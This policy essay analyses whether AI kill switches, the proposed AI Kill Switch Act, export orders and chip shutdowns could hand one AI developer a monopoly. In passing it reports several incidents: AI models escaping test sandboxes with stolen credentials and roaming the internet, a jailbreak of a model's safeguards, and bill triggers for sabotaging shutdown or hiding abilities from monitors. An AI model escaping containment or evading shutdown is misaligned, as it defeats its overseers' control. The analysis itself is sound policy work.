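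The any-one rule has a different weakness if all five states agree to halt everything, because a single state can break the halt by secretly signing for its own chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar trick with firmware, in which every state approves a stricter version and one of them secretly extends the life of the old version in some of its data centers. The western cluster could become the only one running because the others had stopped voluntarily, even though its government had not refused anyone a licence.

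A secret exemption could give its holder a lead in AI development, but not a monopoly on services offered openly, since customers would notice that one service was still running. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which firmware they are running, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that can't sign two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect heat from undeclared data centers, so other states might at least see that a large cluster was still giving off heat.

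Even if all five licensors are honest, the any-one rule protects the eastern developers only against a refusal to sign. The eastern region's government can still order the clusters' owners to switch off chips that have valid licences.

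## Emergency powers that could order a shutdown

An official who can lawfully order a developer to stop doesn't need a switch in the chip or a cloud company's cooperation. The third premise of the monopoly argument is that a crisis would give officials this authority, or an excuse to act without it, and that they would then stop some developers and spare others. The United States had roughly this kind of crisis in the summer of 2026.

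That July, two OpenAI models escaped the restricted environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, Anadolu Agency reported. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), a commentary on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, adds that they roamed the internet for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found that Claude models had got into three outside companies' systems since April, after a vendor had wrongly given them internet access.

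On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* mentions concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so Lieu already had the proposal when the incident gave Congress a reason to listen to it.

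### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to outsiders, for example through a website, if the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

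Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. They would also have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Four kinds of event count as incidents if they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
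- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary of homeland security decides whether an incident has occurred, and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their consent. The secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Possible steps range from slowing the system, cutting its computing power or disabling one capability to suspending it or shutting it down. DHS must consider writing this scale into its rules but doesn't have to adopt it, so the main protection against an excessive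 order is the requirement that it be proportionate.

The company carries out the order. The government gets no shutdown switch of its own and, as Anadolu Agency points out, no direct access to the company's servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which officials can check through audits and inspections.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX alone about $100 million a day for computing power, so a rich developer could afford the fine for some time. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which would be harder for the developer to ignore.

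The bill is not law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties by early October, but no roll-call votes. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four AI security bills that the committee publicised in November, but these deal with other matters, such as protecting AI agents on federal networks.

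If H.R. 9917 doesn't pass by early January 2027, it lapses and Lieu will have to introduce it again. He would do so from a stronger position, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and House Democrats have elected him caucus chair. The White House remains Republican, however, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

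### How an order could spare one developer

Each order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company responsible for the system involved. The secretary could not halt the whole industry as a precaution. In the invented case of the four developers, nobody knew at first whose model was attacking hospitals, so the secretary would have had no clear basis for stopping any of them. The bill therefore suits a selective shutdown better than a general one, which is usually good because developers who have done nothing wrong keep running. To create a monopoly, an official would have to find an incident at every rival.

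A qualifying incident may not be hard to find, because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes no minimum harm. If a developer's systems carried out 10 million tasks a day and pursued a goal nobody intended in one task per million, the developer would have ten possible incidents a day. Its competitors would probably have them too, and the secretary may act on an incident but doesn't have to, so an official could pick the company first and look for the incident afterwards. A trivial incident would not justify a full shutdown, but the secretary makes the first judgement about what is trivial.

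The sabotage trigger is also loosely drafted, because it doesn't require the AI system to carry out the sabotage. An outsider who interfered with a shutdown instruction could apparently create an incident at the company.

The bill does not cover systems that are unavailable to outsiders. While an order kept a competitor's public model offline, a developer could legally reserve its best model for its own researchers, and a government agency could legally run a model of its own.

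The revenue test may leave another gap. Read literally, it counts only what a company earned from the particular system in the previous year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Frontier developers replace their models so often that the newest ones, which matter most to competition, might never qualify on that reading. DHS could read the test more broadly, and the bill also requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, considering anything the secretary finds relevant. A secretary could use this power to exempt a favoured developer, but only through a formal rule, which competitors would see and could challenge.

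An order has no expiry date, but it applies to a model, not to the company's chips, which limits the damage to competition. A developer whose newest model had to stop could run an older one or use the freed chips to train the next. The secretary might try to order actions the bill doesn't list, since the listed ones are only examples. But to give someone a service monopoly, the secretary would have to take down every competitive model rivals offered.

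### Who could overrule the secretary

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. So for up to a week, the official who gave the order could also be the only person reviewing it. The company could appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

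In court, the company's best argument would probably be that the order was disproportionate. If a competitor's model had the same fault and stayed online, that would help show the secretary had acted arbitrarily. But American judges often defer to the executive on national security, and the company would lose customers while it waited for a ruling.

The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, again without a deadline. Congress can make an abuse of the power embarrassing but can't quickly reverse it. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee leaders plan to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, so a suspicious order in 2027 would at least lead to subpoenas.

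The list of incidents is a real limit, because even the events that Lieu's office used to promote the bill may not qualify. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu Agency both note that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. A secretary might reply that a model that has escaped is no longer being tested, since the bill defines red-teaming as a search for weaknesses by staged attack in a controlled environment. In the other event, the dispute over Fable 5, a person had found a way round the model's safeguards and Anthropic knew of no harmful result, so it would be difficult to call this a loss of control.

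### What older laws allow

Congress wrote the main American emergency statutes long before frontier AI was a concern, and none of them fits a shutdown well. The European Union has a newer power designed for AI models.

| Law | Condition | What officials can do | Does it reach AI compute in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Block transactions that involve foreign interests | Mainly where the owner or customer is foreign |
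| Defense Production Act | A need of national defence | Put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Probably, by redirecting it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war, for wired networks | Close communication facilities or take them over | Untested, though it might reach a data center's connections |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | A breach of the act or a serious systemic risk | Have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No, only models on the European market |

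IEEPA is the basis of most American financial sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, and that sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. IEEPA would be much easier to use against a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia than against an American developer serving American customers. The law also bars controls on "informational materials", an exception meant to protect free speech, and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

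The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate scarce facilities, and an aggressive administration might try to assign a developer's cluster to military work. The developer's customers would lose their service, but the machines would keep running for the government. The act is therefore more suited to taking over computing power than to shutting it off. Congress must periodically renew its main powers.

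Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the American law closest to a kill switch. During a war or the threat of one, the president can close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or let a government department use the facility in return for compensation. The legal threshold is the same for all three, so closing a facility is no easier to justify under this law than taking it over. It is unclear whether an AI data center counts as such a facility. If an order covered only the data center's network connections, users would lose access, but a training run inside the building could continue.

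The European Commission can act against a single provider under enforcement powers over general-purpose models that began to apply in August 2026. An order to withdraw a model would close a large market to its developer, but the developer's chips would keep running and its service would continue everywhere else.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case of a government restricting one named AI developer is the American order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser, said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.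 Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right about those abilities, the order stopped one developer's best models while equally capable rivals stayed online.

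The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but also has a stake in it. That stake makes Amazon's involvement poor evidence of an attempt to sabotage a competitor. But the case shows that the evidence for an emergency order may come from one of the target's competitors. Officials will often need evidence from competitors, since few people outside the industry can test frontier models thoroughly.

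Later events make the order look less selective. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. The government was therefore holding back the newest models of two competing developers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies objected to this case-by-case approach. Both also kept selling older models, so customers and competitors still had more than one supplier.

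The controls were also short-lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted them on 30 June and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, though Axios found it unclear what the company had changed. Rozenshtein thinks the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The research organisation CEPA argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. An official who used such an order to help one American developer would also give some of the benefit to China.

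The order's legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals in general. It also treated using a model as an export, although users receive only its answers, not its weights. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

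The order's legal basis was doubtful, but it still kept two frontier models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and continuing to serve customers while a court considered the order would have been a serious risk. This is the best support for the third premise. To get a short shutdown, officials may need only a law that the company can't safely ignore before a judge has interpreted it.

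The officials had no disaster to point to. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, complains that ten days later the administration turned to export law, "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

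### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the US defence department had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would be grounds for excluding it from defence work. Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

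The label is a weak example of denial, because it restricts who may buy from a developer but doesn't restrict the developer's computing power or its other customers. It matters more as evidence about motives. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the export order, so Hegseth's remark doesn't prove that anyone meant the order as punishment. But a company in an open feud with one department has reason to doubt that another will judge its models only on safety, and a court might struggle to tell whether an order was motivated by safety or by the feud.

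### Whether a clear law would be safer

Rep. Ted Lieu draws on this episode to argue for his bill. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from his office, he says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, according to the announcement. The bill would improve on a confidential letter because officials would have to identify an actual incident, keep their response proportionate, report to Congress and defend the order before a named court.

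Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He doubts that officials could act fast enough against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. American law, he adds, does not govern Chinese systems. In 2010 a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared for free speech and did not want a single point of failure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* likewise argues that mandatory switches would endanger the critical infrastructure they are meant to protect.

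Thierer's prediction of misuse is plausible, but rejecting the bill would leave officials with the export letter, which they have already used. Lieu's argument is also incomplete, because his bill adds a new power without limiting the old ones. An official who found the incident list too restrictive could still use export law. The clearer process would protect developers only if Congress also made it the only way to shut down a model, or at least restricted the alternatives.

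Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill definitely says who, the secretary of homeland security. It does fairly well on what would be shut off, which is an AI system and not a company's entire computing power. It does poorly on when, because almost any unintended goal could count as a loss of control. Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted to pause AI development, so the public might sympathize with an official who ordered a shutdown.

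Rozenshtein reports that shortly before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei wanted the power to rest on third-party assessments and to include protection against political favouritism. Lieu's bill requires no outside assessment, and its protection against favouritism is indirect and depends on the court.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, whereas under Lieu's bill a model would stay switched off if the secretary ignored the company's petition.

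Congress could apply that idea to emergency orders by making them lapse after a week or two unless a judge renewed them. It could also require the secretary to explain why comparable models from other companies may keep running. There would be time for both in a real emergency, and a secretary protecting a favoured company would have to defend the choice in court while that company's rivals still had most of their customers.

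## Whether the last developer running would hold a monopoly

The fourth premise is that if an official or a supplier stops every frontier developer but one, the one left running holds a monopoly. "Monopoly" here can mean a service monopoly, a development lead or a decisive strategic advantage, and a developer can have one without the others. It might be a year ahead of its rivals while they all keep selling slightly worse models, or it might be the only one selling for a week without getting any further ahead.

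| | Service monopoly | Development lead | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins | As soon as the last rival stops | Gradually, while rivals can't train | When the holder can use its lead to overpower everyone else |
| Ends | When a rival restarts | When a rival catches up | Possibly never |
| Evidence it would need | Customers can get a frontier model from only one developer | Restarted rivals take months to match the survivor's best model | The survivor's systems defeat other people's defences, and nobody can respond in time |

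### A monopolist without enough chips

A service monopoly needs the least evidence, but the survivor might have too little compute to do much business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. The middle estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. On the middle estimates, OpenAI used the most, but only 28% of the five developers' combined compute.

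In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. If the other four developers divided theirs in the same way, customers of all five were using about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. If only OpenAI were still running, it could meet 28% of that demand with the half it already used for customers. It could meet 57% by using all of its compute for customers, but then its research and training would stop. The survivor would therefore have to choose between serving its rivals' customers and using its compute for research to get ahead of those rivals.

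A sold-out supplier still has power, because it decides who gets served. It could favour the government that ordered the shutdown or refuse a bank that invested in a competitor. A survivor that also owned a cloud business would have more room to expand. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts all of Google's working AI compute at about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, of which DeepMind used a little under half. Google could roughly double DeepMind's share by taking chips away from its other businesses and its cloud tenants, who include Anthropic.

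### What three months are worth

To estimate a development lead, it helps to have a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, so that people can compare models of different ages and makers. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before. If rivals start level with the survivor and stand still for T months while the survivor keeps up this pace, then

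lead in points = 15 × T ÷ 12.

A three-month shutdown gives the survivor 3.75 points and a twelve-month shutdown gives it 15. The 19 days that Fable 5 spent offline in June 2026 would be worth about 0.8 points. A later estimate by Epoch AI, 14 points a year since September 2024, would lower the three-month and twelve-month gains to 3.5 and 14 points.

Individual releases often raise the record by more than the 3.75 points that average progress adds in three months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, against the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those five points equal four months of average progress. A developer that restarted after three months could therefore overtake the one that kept running with a single good release, especially if it had a new model almost finished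 when its machines stopped. Outsiders might even have trouble confirming a 3.75-point lead, because Epoch's 90% range is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and about 5 points wide for the smaller o1-mini.

First place also changes hands often. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a model stays at the top for a median of seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra held Epoch's record for just under ten weeks, from its release on 3 September until 9 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes another change at the top that month on a different index, where Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A three-month shutdown would protect the survivor for nearly twice the median time at the top. That protection would be worth a lot of money, but a lead of that length is well within what the industry is used to.

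The formula leaves out several factors, which would not all change the result in the same direction. The rate of 15 points a year describes whichever developer was ahead at the time, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held that position. A single company can easily go three months without releasing anything better. The last developer running would also have fewer ideas to borrow from rivals, but it would have their customers and their customers' money, which it could use to buy chips. The assumption that rivals start level is fairly realistic for the leading American developers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other.

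### OpenAI's pauses as a test

Nobody has shut down a frontier developer's training by force, so the closest comparison is with OpenAI, which paused some of its own training in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, and had moved resources to safety work. About two weeks later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which topped Epoch's index. Most of the work on that model presumably predated the pause.

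The September pause was broader but short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause lasted 11 days and that it had also stopped using its frontier models internally.

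At 15 points a year, losing 11 days means losing 0.45 points, which is too little to measure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 47 days after the restart. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls it the latest frontier model but finds it less useful in many ways than its intelligence would suggest. Anthropic had taken the record on Epoch's index eight days before that release, and it's impossible to tell whether the pause contributed.

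These pauses are weak evidence about a forced shutdown, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, stopped only part of its work, and kept selling its products throughout. Its engineers also had other useful work to do in the meantime. A developer whose chips were shut down against its will would lose its income the same day, along with its ability to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Without experiments, the developer's staff could still come up with ideas but couldn't find out which ones worked.

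### If AI speeds up AI research

The straight-line formula is too cautious if AI is speeding up AI research, since the survivor would then gain more each month while its rivals stood still. Suppose that the survivor starts at the usual 1.25 points a month and its pace doubles every d months. Its lead after T months is

lead in points = 1.25 × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

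| Survivor's pace | Lead after 3 months | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.75 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 4.1 | 9.0 | 21.6 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 4.5 | 10.8 | 32.5 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 5.4 | 16.2 | 81 |

Feedback adds little to the lead gained from a short shutdown. Even if the pace doubles every six months, it adds less than one point over three months, but it more than doubles the lead over twelve. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate sharply should therefore worry much more about how long an emergency order lasts than about whether officials can issue one. The bottom row shows how sensitive the results of a long shutdown are to feedback. It isn't a forecast, since the survivor would be working 16 times as fast by the end of the year.

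AI developers report that automation is advancing quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* describes a JPMorgan report in which an AI developer said that getting its models to run on AMD's chips now took three days instead of six to twelve months, because newer AI models did the engineering. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) rightly cautions that this is one account with few details. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports second-hand that outside evaluators found Anthropic working twice as fast.

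Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026), however, find that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. A loop would sustain itself if every gain in capability led to another gain at least as large. If each gain instead led to another half its size, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. AI would then double the benefit of each human advance without causing runaway growth, which would still help the last developer running.

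The two sides are partly measuring different things. Anthropic's percentage counts the work that AI leads, whereas the lead model depends on how much faster the finished models improve. If the 26% of the work led by Claude took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Progress of 15 points a year would become about 20, so a three-month shutdown would be worth about 5 points. This estimate is generous, because the tasks Claude leads still take time.

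The index may be accelerating. It rose from 169 to 174 in 67 days, a rate of about 27 points a year, which is nearly twice the trend. But scores rise in jumps, and Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's result "just one data point". If the next few records also come early, the table rows that include feedback will deserve more weight.

### Open models as a ceiling

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit a service monopoly because customers who lose their usual supplier can run one on any chips still working. These customers give up some capability. Epoch AI estimated earlier in 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 5 points at the usual pace of improvement.

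Open models may limit a development lead even more. Suppose a shutdown stops the survivor's closed-model rivals for a year, but open-model developers keep working and stay four months behind the survivor. After four months, the best open model matches the models the stopped rivals had when the shutdown began. After twelve months, it matches the survivor's model from month eight. A rival that restarts then can download it and be four months behind instead of twelve. As long as open development continues, the survivor's lead is about four months, however long the shutdown lasts.

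However, developers of open models need compute too, and an order broad enough to stop them would remove the ceiling. They could also stop publishing their models' weights. TecAdmin notes that nobody can download any of the major models in its November list, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, though PYMNTS reports that Baidu released the weights of a new model that month.

Open developers might also fall further behind without frontier models to learn from. Some of them use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. An analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation removes roughly half of the lead that American developers would otherwise have over Chinese ones (summarised in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). A lone survivor that sold to the public would still supply answers for its followers to train on. It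 could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then give up the income from its service monopoly to protect its development lead.

### Which developers a shutdown would miss

Everything so far has assumed that the closed-model rivals all stop. A switch built into one company's chips would be unlikely to achieve this, even if the company were Nvidia. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the peak processing power of all AI chips sold by the middle of 2026. They supplied about 73% of the estimated capacity for running AI agents, since that work depends heavily on memory and on fast links between chips. Stopping Blackwell chips would therefore interrupt services more than their share of raw processing power suggests. (The 73% is a calculated potential.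 In a test with one large model, a Blackwell chip handled about half as much work as the calculation predicted.)

Stopping every Nvidia chip in the world would affect AI developers very unevenly. According to Epoch AI's documentation, OpenAI predominantly uses Nvidia chips, while Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew an estimated half of the power in Anthropic's clusters at the end of 2025. Google's own TPUs made up about three-quarters of its compute, and Epoch AI found that they gave Google more compute than any other company at that time. OpenAI would therefore have almost no compute left, but Google and Anthropic would both keep running. Competition would suffer, but neither company would hold a monopoly because customers could still choose between the two.

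The share of computing power that could be shut off through Nvidia is also likely to shrink. According to Exame, JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest has since lowered his estimate of the company's share of future computing agreements from 39% to 28%, or about 12 of 44 gigawatts. Custom chips made with Broadcom account for 23%, AMD's GPUs for 18%, Trainium for 16% and Google's TPUs for 14%. These figures cover capacity announced for 2026 and later, and developers may not build all of it. The 28% also can't be compared directly with Nvidia's older share of over 80%, which Exame explains measured revenue from AI chips between 2023 and 2025, not power capacity. Still, a shutdown through chips would need the cooperation of more and more companies, some of which compete with each other in AI.

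A government could reach all of those makers' chips on its own territory. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the same research, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. An order covering every data center in the United States could therefore stop nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and practically all of the leading American developers, except for any clusters they use abroad.

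Chinese developers would keep running. Their compute is hard to estimate because the total depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, but claims to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. If that estimate is correct, China as a whole had more compute in April 2026 than OpenAI had a few months earlier, but it was split among many companies.

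If its American rivals were shut down, the survivor's main competitors would be Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, or 8.75 points at the recent pace. An American survivor would have a monopoly only over customers who care about that lag or are not allowed to use Chinese models.

Epoch AI found that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under an order that covered only their models, banks, universities and small companies could still use the rest to run open models.

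### Switching off 60% of rivals' compute

The effect of a partial shutdown depends heavily on which developers lose compute. Suppose Google DeepMind is the survivor, chosen only because a switch in Nvidia's chips would affect it least, and the other four developers lose 60% of their combined compute. The shutdown could take 60% from each, or it could stop OpenAI and Meta completely, since together they had almost exactly 60% of the four developers' total. The table uses Epoch's middle estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

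| Developer | Before | 60% off each rival | OpenAI and Meta stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| DeepMind's share of what is running | 26% | 47% | 47% |

DeepMind ends up with the same share either way. When OpenAI and Meta stop completely, Anthropic continues at full strength and can take on many of their customers. DeepMind then has two fewer competitors, but it has no service monopoly and no lead over Anthropic.

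Taking 60% of every rival's compute would help DeepMind more, but it still wouldn't give DeepMind a service monopoly. OpenAI would keep 0.70 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what it had at the end of 2024. If it had been using half of its compute for customers, the remaining chips could handle 80% of that work, provided it gave up research. Customers would notice longer waits and stricter limits. With no compute left for OpenAI's researchers, DeepMind would gain on it at the full 1.25 points a month. A partial shutdown like this could give DeepMind a development lead while the market still looked competitive from outside.

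If each rival instead kept the same balance between customers and research, the lead would grow more slowly. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. Rivals reduced to 40% of their compute would face a 2.5-fold disadvantage, or 1.3 doublings, which implies a lead of a little over four months, or about two if distillation lets them recover half of it. By the same calculation, a shutdown would have to remove about 92% of rivals' compute to open a one-year lead, even without distillation. The estimate comes from comparing American and Chinese developers and may not apply to a sudden cut. But if it's even roughly right, a substantial development lead requires a shutdown that reaches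 nearly all of rivals' compute or completely halts their research.

The same arithmetic applies to a real case of partial denial, the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters abroad make up about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s, or about what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Losing a third is a 1.5-fold disadvantage, which would set China back about two months by the Institute's figures. ChinaTalk's six-month figure appears to measure how far China's compute would fall behind, and compute grows faster than capability. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and without enforcement the gain could be close to nothing.

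### From a lead to power

A decisive strategic advantage would take much more than a lead on an index, and there has been little sign since 2023 that a lead of a few months is enough. American developers have been ahead of Chinese ones by an average of seven months over that period, and this has not enabled the United States to dominate China. A seven-month lead may matter more in future, when AI systems can do things that a state has reason to fear, but anyone who claims that a three-month shutdown would be decisive has to explain why a few months would matter so much more than they have since 2023.

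One possible explanation is that some abilities matter far more than their contribution to a score. The first model that could break widely used encryption would give its owner a great deal of power, even if it were only 3 points ahead, while a model slightly better at office work would give its owner little. Broken encryption is no longer a remote worry. After recent advances in cryptography, thezvi writes, the American government and companies including Google and Microsoft are urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Whether a short lead is decisive would then depend on whether the survivor happened to reach such an ability while its rivals were stopped, and whether defenders had already changed their systems.

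A frontier developer left alone would have better hacking tools than anyone else, but people with open models could still do serious damage, including to the survivor. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. A sole survivor with a model like this could find ways into many systems before anyone else knew about them. But Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and its attacks could read files from a visitor's computer. It failed to do the same to Chrome.

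The last developer running would also have to use the model's abilities to control people who resist. For that it would need a government's help, a great deal of money, or machines that could do the work of soldiers and officials. It would have to do this before its rivals recovered or their governments retaliated.

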